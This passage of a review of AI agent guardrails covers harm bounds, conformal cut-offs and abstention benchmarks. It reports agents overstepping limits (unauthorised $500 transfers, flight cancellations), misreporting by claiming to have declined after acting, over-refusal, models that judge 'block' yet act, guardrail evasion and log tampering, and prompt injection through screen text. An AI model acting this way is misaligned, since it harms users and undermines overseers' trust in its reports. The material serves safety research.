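| Copies with a few originals mixed in | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
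| The only copy of a team's archive | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

The usual approach is to average the theories' estimates of the chance of harm, weighted by their posteriors, which gives about 0.014. The proposed guardrail instead drops every theory below a plausibility cut-off and uses the highest remaining estimate. That estimate is 0.05 with a cut-off of 5%, which excludes the third theory, and 0.9 with a cut-off of 0.5%, which keeps all three. At a risk tolerance of 2%, averaging permits the deletion and both cut-offs block it. At a tolerance of 10%, only the 0.5% cut-off blocks it.

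The plausibility cut-off therefore acts as a safety margin. The β-scaled bounds in the last section widen smoothly as σ grows, but this margin changes in jumps. Lowering the cut-off from just above 1% to just below it raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.9.

Unlike an average, the result also depends on how finely someone has divided the theories. Suppose the third theory came in three versions, each naming a different team as the owner and each with a weight of 0.33%. A 0.5% cut-off would then drop all three, and the estimate would fall from 0.9 to 0.05 even though nothing about the files had changed.

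If the weights are right, the average is the chance of harm, and over many unrelated decisions it gives operators the harm rate they asked for. But if the agent faces a hundred folders with the same history, one theory is true of them all. The agent would then do harm 1.44 times on average, which includes a 1% chance of doing harm about 90 times. The weights also depend on a choice of prior. The worst-case rule is less sensitive to that choice, because a theory's exact weight doesn't matter once it is above the cut-off.

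### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The worst-case rule protects people only if the true theory stays in the running. Bengio and colleagues prove two results about this.

The first theorem covers independent data, meaning separate draws from a source that doesn't change. If the true theory has some prior weight and no two theories make identical predictions, its posterior approaches 1 as data accumulate. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, then uses that theory's chance of harm as its estimate. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any other theory the guardrail picks must predict at least as high a chance of harm, so the estimate is at least as high as the true chance. For the folder, the products are 0.0009, 0.0045 and 0.009, so the guardrail would use the third theory's 0.9. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is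 enough.

An agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. The second result allows for this. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least c times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Here c is the plausibility cut-off. If

c < δ × prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guardrail never drops the true theory, and the true chance of harm is never above the highest estimate it uses. A single δ covers the agent's whole life.

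If the folder holds the only copy of the archive, the true theory had a prior of 0.20. A cut-off of 0.5% then corresponds to a δ of just over 2.5%, and a cut-off of 5% to a δ of just over 25%.

The proof works because data from the true theory seldom count heavily against it. In the archive example, 1 divided by the true theory's posterior starts at 1/0.20, or 5. It has a 2% chance of rising to 100, if nothing turns out to have opened the files, and a 98% chance of falling to 3.06, if something has. The average is still 5. A quantity that is never negative and doesn't rise on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If the chance were higher than 5%, an investor could make money on average by buying at 5 and selling at 100.

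δ is not the chance of harm. Even when the bound holds, each permitted action may carry a risk right up to the tolerance, and these risks accumulate.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a problem small enough for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. The agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, like the levers of slot machines, in a set-up called a bandit. Each arm has up to ten visible features. Each feature that is also on a hidden list adds 1 to the arm's average reward, and the rewards vary with random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start.

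If a reward exceeds a set level, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. That level is the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks every arm. The table shows the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost none at strict tolerances, many at 10% | The benchmark |
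| Averages over theories | None at strict tolerances, frequent at looser ones | Generally below the benchmark |
| Rule for independent data | Few | Low |
| Cut-off near 0 | Few, because it blocks almost everything | Low |
| Middling cut-off | Similar to averaging | Similar to averaging |
| Cut-off near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely blocks anything | Higher, until early explosions reduce it |

Even a guardrail with perfect knowledge allowed many explosions at a tolerance of 10%, because taking 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

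No cut-off clearly beat averaging. Middling cut-offs sometimes gave less reward and more explosions than averaging, and sometimes more reward and fewer explosions. The test favoured averaging because the hidden lists were equally likely, as the prior assumed, so it couldn't show whether the worst-case rule protects against a bad prior, which is the main reason to want it.

It does show how much the guarantee restricts the agent. The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a δ of 5% requires a cut-off below about 0.00005. At the first step, the guardrail then has to take every list into account, including the one on which all ten features yield reward. By a rough calculation, that list alone would make the guardrail block every arm in more than half of the episodes, even at a tolerance of 10%.

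In a second test, the agent chose arms at random with no guardrail, and the researchers checked how often the worst-case estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With large cut-offs, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, the same cut-offs usually gave an estimate that was too low. The less dangerous arms accounted for the good overall figure. Similarly, a noise limit based on all whales could look protective but fail to protect beaked whales.

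### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The paper's agent collects its theories, starting with the most probable, until they cover a set share of the posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward under those theories, without a separate guardrail. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person, and is more likely to do so when the mentor might get much more reward than the plan's worst case.

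They prove that an agent with enough pessimism will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even a catastrophe that nobody has described to it. The proof imagines a doomsday copy of the true theory, identical to it until the event happens, after which all reward is zero. Until then the copy predicts exactly what the true theory predicts, so no data can count against one and not the other. As long as the agent heeds the copy, any plan that causes the event looks worthless. The chance that this protection fails is at most

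(1 − share covered) / (prior of the true theory × relative weight of the copy)

Suppose the true theory has a prior of one in a thousand and the copy has a millionth of that. To keep the chance of failure to 5%, the agent has to cover all but 5 parts in 100 billion of the posterior.

The same argument applies to harmless events. There is also a doomsday copy in which disaster follows the first time the agent opens a certain spreadsheet, and no data can refute it until somebody opens the spreadsheet. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every unprecedented disaster will therefore tend to avoid anything unprecedented. Michael Cohen (2020), in a forum post with the same title, admits that he doesn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah comments on the post that the agent might end up always deferring to the mentor.

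Some needless stops are unavoidable in any case. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, when danger depends on what a program does, no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A guardrail therefore can't be perfect for arbitrary code, but it could still be right nearly all the time on the programs an agent actually writes.

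A mentor can make strict pessimism practical. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, introduced the plausibility cut-off that Bengio and colleagues later used. Their agent imitates a mentor by taking each action with the lowest probability that any plausible theory of the mentor assigns to it. It asks the mentor with the remaining probability. They advise setting the cut-off a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the true theory.

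In a test of this guardrail at a simulated travel agency, the agent had to choose restaurants for three fussy clients. A client would quit once the choices clearly no longer matched their tastes. The agent had 531,441 theories and a cut-off of 0.00000000000001. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a restaurant, it asked the mentor only about 487 times on average. No client quit in 20 runs.

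The bandit guardrail achieved almost nothing with a very low cut-off. The results probably differ because every question to the travel agent's mentor produced an example that counted against some of the wrong theories, while a blocked action in the bandit taught the agent nothing. A low cut-off seems practical when somebody is available to answer questions, and much less so when the agent can only stop.

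### What the bound takes for granted

The true theory must be among those the guardrail considers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it does so 40% of the time. The posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other. If heads is the harm, the guardrail will at times be almost sure that the risk is 40% when it is 50%. With independent data, the posterior does concentrate on the theories closest to the truth, but such a theory can predict most things well and still be wrong about harm.

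A computer must also be able to calculate the posterior. This is easy for 1,024 lists but not for theories about everything an agent might interact with, and finding the plausible theories is harder still. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio suggests training neural networks to approximate the posterior. He points out that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the exact posterior without any new data. This would help, but even an exact posterior over the wrong theories gives no guarantee.

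An approximate guardrail also has errors that an agent can find. Suppose it wrongly passes one harmful action in a thousand. If the agent tries a thousand harmful variants and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The agent doesn't have to intend this, because a search for actions that pass will also find the guardrail's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues list the problem as open, and their bound doesn't account for it.

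Finally, somebody has to specify what counts as harm. The theories can include different readings of a vague instruction, and the guardrail will use the most pessimistic plausible one. This could help prevent tampering with the data on harm. Suppose those data come from a log. The theories "harm is what happened" and "harm is what the log records" fit the data equally well until somebody alters the log, and a low enough cut-off will probably keep both until then. If altering the log is also harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can block the initial attempt. The guardrail still needs data that carry some information about harm, and the paper leaves open how to produce them.

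### Does the guarantee assume its own conclusion?

A 2026 essay, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, accepts the theorem but doubts that anyone can establish its main condition. To know that the bound applies, developers would have to check that one of their theories correctly describes every detail of the world that matters for harm. The essay argues that for an agent that works in many areas, this is the original safety problem restated. If the condition fails, the bound gives no protection, not even an approximate one.

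The best reply is in a later paper by some of the same researchers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prior over every theory, of any length, that someone could write in words, mathematics or computer code, with more weight on shorter theories. This would include every known scientific model, so developers wouldn't have to check each area separately.

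The difficulty is that the true theory might get very little weight. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a prior of about 10^−30. Under the worst-case rule, a δ of 5% would then need a cut-off below 4 × 10^−32, and the guardrail would have to account for doomsday copies of almost every theory. The long list is more likely to include the true theory, but it makes the margin so wide that the agent could do very little.

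Cohen and Hutter suggest a partial solution. If a mentor acts first for a long time, the resulting posterior can serve as the new prior, and it may give the true theory a large weight. This seems the most promising approach, but the operator can't know that weight without knowing which theory is true, and so still has to guess the number that determines the cut-off.

The guardrail in the 2026 design uses a single estimate that approximates the average over theories, instead of the worst-case rule. It blocks an action that raises the odds of harm too far above what they would be if the system did nothing. Developers set this limit low to allow for estimation error, so the safety margin now comes from the limit instead of a plausibility cut-off. If the folder's files had a 0.1% chance of loss anyway, deleting them would multiply the odds of harm by about 15, and a tenfold limit would block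 the deletion. The same limit would permit an action that raises the chance of harm from 10% to 40%, because that multiplies the odds by only six. An operator would presumably also want an absolute cap on the chance of harm.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also concede much of the essay's point. Their safety argument is relative to the posterior, not the real world, and they say their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. Developers also have to check or assume that many individually acceptable actions won't add up to an unacceptable risk.

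The essay overstates what the worst-case rule needs, because a false theory also protects people if it is plausible and does not understate the action's danger. Before the TGN1412 trial, heeding the immunologist's warning would have been enough, and a guardrail with a low cut-off might have done so. However, the theorem ensures only that the true theory is not dropped, and a false one can lose its weight before it is needed. Developers can at least check whether the theories people held before past accidents would have led the guardrail to block the action.

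## Calibrated cut-offs for an agent's actions

An operator who doesn't want a guardrail to depend on theories of the world can instead choose a cut-off using past actions labelled harmful or harmless. Conformal risk control is a statistical method for doing this. Its guarantee holds even if the risk scores are poor, as long as new cases resemble the old ones, but the guarantee is narrower than it first appears.

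### Choosing the cut-off

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores its risk between 0 and 1, based on the screen and the user's goal. The phone carries out any action that scores at or below the cut-off. A second model, the Diagnostician, reviews any action that scores higher and either stops the task, requests the user's confirmation or has the agent reconsider.

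To set the cut-off, the operator needs a calibration set of n labelled actions that the Guardian did not see in training. They choose the highest cut-off for which

(harmful actions let through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 50 labelled actions, the left-hand side is at least 1/51, or about 2%, so no cut-off meets a 1% limit. With 99, a cut-off meets the limit only if it lets through none of the harmful actions. With 999, it can let through up to nine.

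| Labelled actions | Harmful actions that may pass, α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | no cut-off qualifies | no cut-off qualifies |
| 99 | 4 | 0 | no cut-off qualifies |
| 999 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 499 | 99 | 9 |

The added 1 stands for the next action, which nobody has labelled yet. The formula counts this action as harmful and let through, which is the worst case. If the old and new actions come from the same source in no particular order, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its average chance of being a harmful action that gets through is then no higher than the share of such actions among all n + 1, which the formula keeps at or below α. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Conformal Risk Control* for any measure of harm that has a known maximum and never falls as the cut-off rises.

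The operator doesn't have to assume that the harm threshold follows a lognormal or any other particular distribution. If the Guardian is bad at recognising danger, more harmful actions in the calibration set get low scores, and the cut-off has to come down. When Feng and colleagues removed Goal-Lock, a rule that makes the Guardian treat text on the screen as evidence and never as instructions, the cut-off for a 5% limit fell from 0.952 to 0.378.

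### What a 1% limit covers

Feng and colleagues write that an α of 1% ensures that, on average, "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful". The formula doesn't ensure this, because it divides by all proposed actions, including those the Guardian holds back. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions and the phone carries out 200 of them. A 1% limit allows ten harmful executions on average, which is 5% of the actions carried out. The difference is small for CORA, which executes about nine actions in ten, but it would be large for a safeguard that blocks most proposed actions.

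Limiting the harmful share of executed actions is harder, because that share can fall as the cut-off rises. A slightly higher cut-off might let through fifty more harmless actions and no harmful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their formula can fail badly for measures that can both rise and fall as the cut-off rises.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) directly limits the share of executed actions that do harm, and is designed to choose a safe cut-off with high probability. This takes far more data. To certify a 1% limit with 90% confidence when choosing among 20 cut-offs, its formula needs about 26,500 executed actions, even if none of them did harm. In a simulation with 40,000 labelled actions, the strictest limit it could certify was 1.4%, although the true risk at that setting was only 0.35%. Much of the data requirement comes from using a general-purpose bound that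 isn't tighter when harm is rare. When harm is recorded as yes or no, an exact calculation would need only about 530 harmless actions to certify the same 1% limit.

CORA's formula needs less data because it limits only an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, explains that this average is taken over both the new case and the calibration data. An operator has only one calibration set, though, and it may give a cut-off that exceeds the limit. By a standard calculation for a 1% limit, about one calibration set in twenty gives a cut-off with a true harm rate above 3% if the set has 99 actions, and above 1.6% if it has 999. An operator who plans to use the same cut-off for a million actions should therefore want a much larger calibration set than the minimum.

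The basic formula also leaves out severity, so deleting a photo album counts the same as liking the wrong post. Under Angelopoulos and colleagues' theorem, an operator can weight harms between 0 and 1. If a deletion counts as 1 and a mistaken like as 0.01, a 1% limit with 999 cases permits nine deletions or 900 mistaken likes. Someone still has to choose the weights, which involves the same value judgement as setting the cost ratio in the server example.

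Zhang and colleagues used a simulation to compare safeguards that checked risky actions, sandboxed them or sent them for human approval, all with the same amount of computing. When the safeguard ranked actions by the chance of an error, 14.75% of 20-action tasks included a serious mistake. When it ranked them by that chance multiplied by severity, the figure fell to 5.82%, but people had to approve nearly twice as many actions. The results depend on assumptions about how well each kind of check works, so they are better evidence that accounting for severity helps than they are for the exact percentages.

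### From one action to a whole task

An agent with a 1% chance of harm per action has a 63% chance of doing harm at least once in 100 independent actions. If harmful actions come in clusters, that chance is lower, but the damage is greater in a task where harm occurs.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, tested how often tasks can involve harm even when the rate of harm per action is low. They used 984 recorded tasks from each of two small language models on AgentDojo, a test that uses hidden text to divert an agent from its user's request. One safeguard limited the harm per action, calculated as a task's total harm divided by its number of actions. The safeguard kept this rate within the limit, but at three of the four settings reported, harm occurred in 13.3%, 13.3% and 22.5% of tasks, the same as with no safeguard.

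To fix this, they calibrate on whole tasks. They replay each recorded task up to the point where a given cut-off would have stopped it, and count the task as harmful if any harm occurred before then. The formula is CORA's, with tasks in place of actions. Average harm stayed below every limit they report, but at the strictest limits the safeguard stopped nearly every task.

Calibrating on whole tasks need not take more labelling than calibrating on single actions. To keep the chance of harm over 100 independent actions to 5%, an operator calibrating on single actions would need a limit of about 0.05% per action, and so at least 1,950 labelled actions. Calibrating on tasks takes at least 19 tasks, or 1,900 actions at 100 per task. It also doesn't require the actions within a task to be independent, so it seems clearly better whenever recordings of whole tasks are available.

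Whole-task labels also catch harms that no single action reveals. An agent might read a private certificate, copy a field into a note and later email the note to an outsider. The email looks harmless to anyone who didn't see where the note came from. Yu and colleagues prove that a scorer without this history has to stop a lot of harmless work to limit such harms. Suppose a tenth of outgoing emails leak private data and the scorer can't tell them from the others. To keep leaks to 1% of all outgoing emails, it has to block at least 90% of the harmless ones too. Giving the scorer the relevant history can avoid these needless stops, which no choice of cut-off can do.

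Another approach is to give each task a risk budget and require checks once the agent has used it up. Zhang and colleagues tried this, and the share of tasks with a serious mistake rose from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computation. Agents often used up the budget early, and the checks then went to low-risk actions near the end.

### CORA on test phones

Feng and colleagues built a test called Phone-Harm, with 150 harmful and 150 normal tasks. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In another third, text on the screen is meant to redirect the agent, and in the rest the agent is prone to making a dangerous mistake. The table gives percentages of all steps.

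| System | Harmful steps executed, harmful tasks | Steps executed, harmful tasks | Steps sent for review, harmful tasks | Harmful steps executed, all tasks | Steps sent for review, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 37.5 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.84 | 43.3 | 7.7 | 0.42 | 3.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73 | 54.6 | 7.7 | 2.87 | 3.9 |
| AutoGLM | 3.58 | 44.4 | 1.6 | 1.79 | 0.8 |
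| AutoGLM with keyword rules | 24.37 | 47.5 | 46.2 | – | – |
| AutoGLM with a second model as critic | 4.30 | 46.5 | 3.9 | – | – |
| CORA | 4.37 | 79.8 | 19.2 | 2.19 | 9.8 |

CORA runs on top of AutoGLM, yet its harm rate was higher than AutoGLM's alone. It also executed many more steps, and a smaller share of those steps were harmful, 5.3% against AutoGLM's 6.4%. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, relying on their own judgement, did far less harm than either. The paper calls the share of steps executed the "goal achievement rate" and presents CORA's 79.8% as a major advantage. But an agent can execute a step without finishing the task, and if the task is harmful, executing the step may be wrong.

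Some of the figures also don't fit the paper's definitions. The harm rate among executed steps can't be lower than the rate among all steps, but for GPT-5 the paper gives 0.34% for executed steps and 0.40% for all steps. Comparisons between systems are therefore rough. A language model labelled the actions as harmful or harmless, and for two of the three kinds of harmful task it was told to call an action harmless if the evidence was insufficient, so all the reported harm rates are probably somewhat low.

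A separate test measured actual task success on 20 harmless tasks from the public AndroidWorld collection. CORA completed eight, AutoGLM six and GPT-5 eleven. This suggests the safeguard doesn't make the agent much less capable, but the two-task difference between CORA and AutoGLM could easily be chance.

CORA's rate of needless stops varied widely between tests. On Phone-Harm's normal tasks, it sent 0.42% of steps for review. On MobileRisk, another public test, it flagged 76% of the unsafe cases but also 54% of the safe ones.

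The clearest test of the cut-off itself used 1,075 held-out actions and a 5% limit. CORA executed 90% of the actions, and 2.42% of all the actions were both harmful and executed. That is surprisingly far below the limit, because the formula normally produces a rate close to it. When Angelopoulos and colleagues used the formula with 1,000 images and a 10% limit on the share of polyp tissue that a medical image model missed, the model missed 9.9% on average. CORA's rate may have been low because its calibration cases were more dangerous than its test cases. If the calibration cases had been less dangerous than the test cases, harm would have exceeded the limit.

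The same test shows a drawback of always choosing the highest cut-off that qualifies. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the agent would have executed about 45 fewer actions, 20 of them harmful. Few operators would accept 20 harmful actions to gain 25 harmless ones, but the formula permits it because the total stays under 5%. Operators should treat the calibrated cut-off as an upper bound and check what the last few points of risk tolerance gain them.

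The Diagnostician can also undo some of the protection. In another test with 1,075 actions, Feng and colleagues used the same cut-off and measured the results after the Diagnostician's review. The share of actions executed rose to 93.3% and harm rose to 5.67%, above the limit. If these were the same actions, nearly all the extra ones executed were harmful. The calibration formula covers only what the Guardian lets through, so an operator should calibrate the whole system, including any later review that can release a blocked action.

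### When new cases differ from old ones

The Phone-Harm tasks were written separately from CORA's calibration data, so strictly speaking the guarantee doesn't apply to them. It wouldn't apply to most real phones either, because people install new apps and developers redesign old ones.

CORA includes a correction for this kind of distribution shift. It weights each calibration case by its app's share of current use divided by the app's share of the calibration set, within set bounds. Suppose a payment app accounts for 20 of 999 calibration cases, or about 2%, but 10% of what the agent now does. Each payment case then counts about five times, and each of the others about 0.92 times. The formula also gives the unlabelled next action the largest weight, in case it is a payment. At a 1% limit, the cut-off may let through one harmful payment or five other harmful actions in the calibration set,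 compared with nine of any kind without the weights.

This corrects for how often people use each app but not for changes within an app. If the payment app moves its "confirm" button to where "cancel" used to be, the old cases mislead however they are weighted. An app missing from the calibration set has no cases to weight. Feng and colleagues don't claim that the correction restores the full guarantee, and they report no separate results for it.

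An operator can also recalibrate as new labels arrive, but each new calibration is another chance to pick a cut-off that only looks safe. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) handles this by dividing the permitted chance of error among all the cut-offs and all future periods. The first period gets 61%, the second 15% and the third 7%, and all later periods share the remaining 17%. In each period the system uses the highest cut-off that passes, or does nothing if none passes.

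### Capping the departure from a safe policy

Some distribution shift comes from the agent itself. A new policy trained to earn more reward takes different actions, so the old policy's record no longer describes what the agent will do. But developers know exactly how the choices have changed, because they can calculate how likely each policy is to take any action. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses these probabilities to decide how far the new policy may depart from a safe one.

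Their method caps the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. For a cap β, each action gets a probability proportional to

min(new probability, β × safe probability)

Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, while the new policy chooses them 30%, 30% and 40% of the time. In 1,000 recorded actions from the safe policy, C was chosen ten times and caused harm in five of them, while A and B never caused harm.

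| Cap β | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 46% | 46% | 8% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 8.5% |
| No cap | 30% | 30% | 40% | 23.1% |

To estimate the risk, the method weights each recorded action by how much more often the capped policy would take it. It then adds one imaginary harmful case with the largest possible weight, which serves the same purpose as the added 1 in CORA's formula. With a 5% tolerance, the highest permitted cap here is about 5.5. The search starts from the safe policy and stops at the first cap that fails, even if a higher one would pass. Without this rule, developers would tend to pick a cap whose estimated risk was too low by chance.

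The guarantee is looser than α by a small amount that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. With a tolerance of 5% and a typical change of 2% in the cap, the bound is 6.9%. The exact weights take too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the largest weight comes from a sample that could miss a rare action. The safe policy must also take every action at least occasionally, and users' requests must stay similar over time. Within those limits, this seems a better basis for a margin than CORA's app weights, because the developers can calculate the shift instead of guessing it.

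Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments. The first, which doesn't use the cap, tests an extension of conformal risk control to measures that can go up and down, such as the harmful share of executed actions. They split a language model's answers to medical questions into separate claims and dropped those with low confidence scores, to limit the share of false claims among the rest. That share stayed within the limit at every setting, and the method kept at least as many true claims as two more cautious methods.

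In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from in data on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. It tended to choose records for which its predictions were uncertain, and the researchers had marked many of these as off limits. With the cap, violations stayed at the 20% target, and in some cases the program's predictions were more accurate than without the cap.

The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences for an artificial problem that imitates protein design. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Moderate caution gave slightly better designs than no caution, probably because the model wasted fewer trials on rule-breaking sequences.

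"Moderate" here means a tolerance above 60%, which is far too loose for payments or deleting files. An infeasible sequence also does no harm beyond wasting a trial. The result shows that a safety margin's benefits can outweigh its drawbacks when unsafe actions also tend to be useless, but an action that harms someone else may still serve the agent's goal very well.

### Raising caution after each harm

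Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Their agent always has a safe default, such as doing nothing. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of the default. The agent picks the action with the highest

usefulness − λ × penalty

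and after seeing the result it updates λ, its level of caution:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, and η sets the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1, a harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to reverse the increase from one harmful action.

They prove that the average loss over N actions is at most

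α + ((λ_safe − λ_start) / η + 1) / N

where λ_safe is a level of caution at which the agent always chooses the default. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. If λ has to rise from 0 to 1 in steps of η = 0.1, the bound for a 5% target is 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The guarantee is therefore weak at the start, when the operator knows least about the agent.

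Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. A language model counted the ethical violations that the agent could have avoided. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Target | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
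| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

A 15% target cut violations by about 40% without reducing reward, but a 5% target eliminated most of the agent's possible gain over the default. Harm rates also stayed close to their targets in a second test on programming tasks.

The method works only if the default is harmless and somebody notices each harm reasonably soon. Overman and Bayati prove that limited delays and random errors in the reports weaken the bound only slightly. But if an action caused a data leak that nobody discovered, it would count as harmless and make the agent less cautious.

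They warn that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it learns from harm that has already happened. If each of an agent's actions had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting the only copy of a database, the agent would typically take thousands of harmless actions before the deletion, and each one would make it slightly less cautious.

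## Whether language-model agents stop or ask in time

Most AI agents are language models that call tools. Unless an operator adds a calibrated cut-off or a guardrail, the model decides when an action is too risky. In recent tests, models often went ahead when they should have stopped and sometimes stopped when nothing was wrong.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

An agent that refuses everything looks safe on a test containing only dangerous tasks. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act in the first task of each pair, while the second changes one detail that makes acting wrong. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a temporary folder, but in the second version the files are labeled as not to be deleted. An agent passes the pair only if it acts in the first task and declines or asks in the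 second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses randomly between acting and declining can't be expected to score above 25%.

They ran 17 models in four agent set-ups, meaning the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. Needless stops therefore affected at most 19.4% of the first kind, since some of those failures were probably ordinary mistakes. On the second kind, the runs ended as follows:

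| What the agent did when it should have declined | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back, and declined or asked | 59.9% |
| Held back, but did not tell the user that anything was wrong | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then said it had declined | 2.6% |

By this breakdown, the rate of wrongful action is about 22%, not the 41% that the pass rate suggests.

The last row is the most worrying, because the user gets a false assurance on top of the damage. It covers 115 runs. Of these, 98 were on tasks that called for a change such as a payment or a cancellation, and they make up 4.4% of all runs on such tasks. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sent unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Checking first would have taken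 almost no effort in either case.

The models refused tasks that would have changed something about as often as tasks that only asked for a report (63% and 62%). Under the formula from the first section, an agent should accept less risk when an error does more damage, but these models apparently didn't.

Skill at the task didn't help models decline correctly either. If acting correctly and declining correctly were unrelated, the average model would get both right in about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), and it actually did so in 45.7%. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at declining.

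The two best models each passed just under 60% of the pairs, but Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks to carry out and 65.4% of those to decline, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. If one task in twenty should be declined, Opus 4.7 is the better choice only when failing to decline is at least 20 times as bad as failing to act. Dangerous tasks are probably rarer than that in ordinary office work, which would make the required ratio higher.

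The tests all ran in 42 simulated environments. GPT-5.4 generated the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. GPT-5.4 also judged the agents' replies, although it was one of the models being tested. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and rated 94 to 98% of them well designed. Ordinary code checked the logs for forbidden actions, so the rate of wrongful action is less likely to be distorted by a judge's errors than the other results.

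### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

In some AgentAbstain tasks, the reason to stop emerged only partway through. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent received the tool result that revealed the problem but did not act on it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied this gap in three models whose internal workings can be inspected. They presented each scenario in two ways, asking the model either to judge whether a proposed action should be allowed or blocked, or to choose its next action from a list. In 60 test cases, the action was possible but against the stated policy. Qwen3-32B judged "block" but still preferred the action in 16 of these cases, Mistral Small 3.2 in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

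One possible explanation is that the model's internal activity stops reflecting the danger when it moves from judging to acting. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it was judging, to tell permitted from forbidden actions. The classifier still worked fairly well on activity recorded while the model was choosing an action, scoring between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the information was still present when the model acted.

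The researchers then altered the model's internal activity directly. A change that pushed the model's judgement firmly towards "block" had only 1 to 4% as much effect on its choice of action as a change aimed at the choice itself. They conclude that the internal activity controlling the judgement only weakly affects the action. If so, training a model to recognise danger better may not make it behave more safely.

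A written "block" verdict supplied from outside the model strongly shifted the models' choices. This suggests running the safety judgement as a separate step and giving the model the result, or better, having ordinary software enforce it. The evidence is limited to fairly small models in a simulated workspace. The counts also reflect which action a model rated as more probable, not what it did, so they aren't rates of harmful behaviour.

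Larger models show a similar gap in their behavior. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding tasks with a deliberate blocker to eight configurations of frontier models, for 19,371 runs in all. The agents gathered enough evidence to show that they were stuck but carried on, and they made most of their undesired requests after that point. A tool for handing the problem to a person helped, and so did an outside monitor. But 35.7% of the handover notes only partly described how far the agent had got, which is what the person taking over most needs to know.

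### Telling the agent that it may quit

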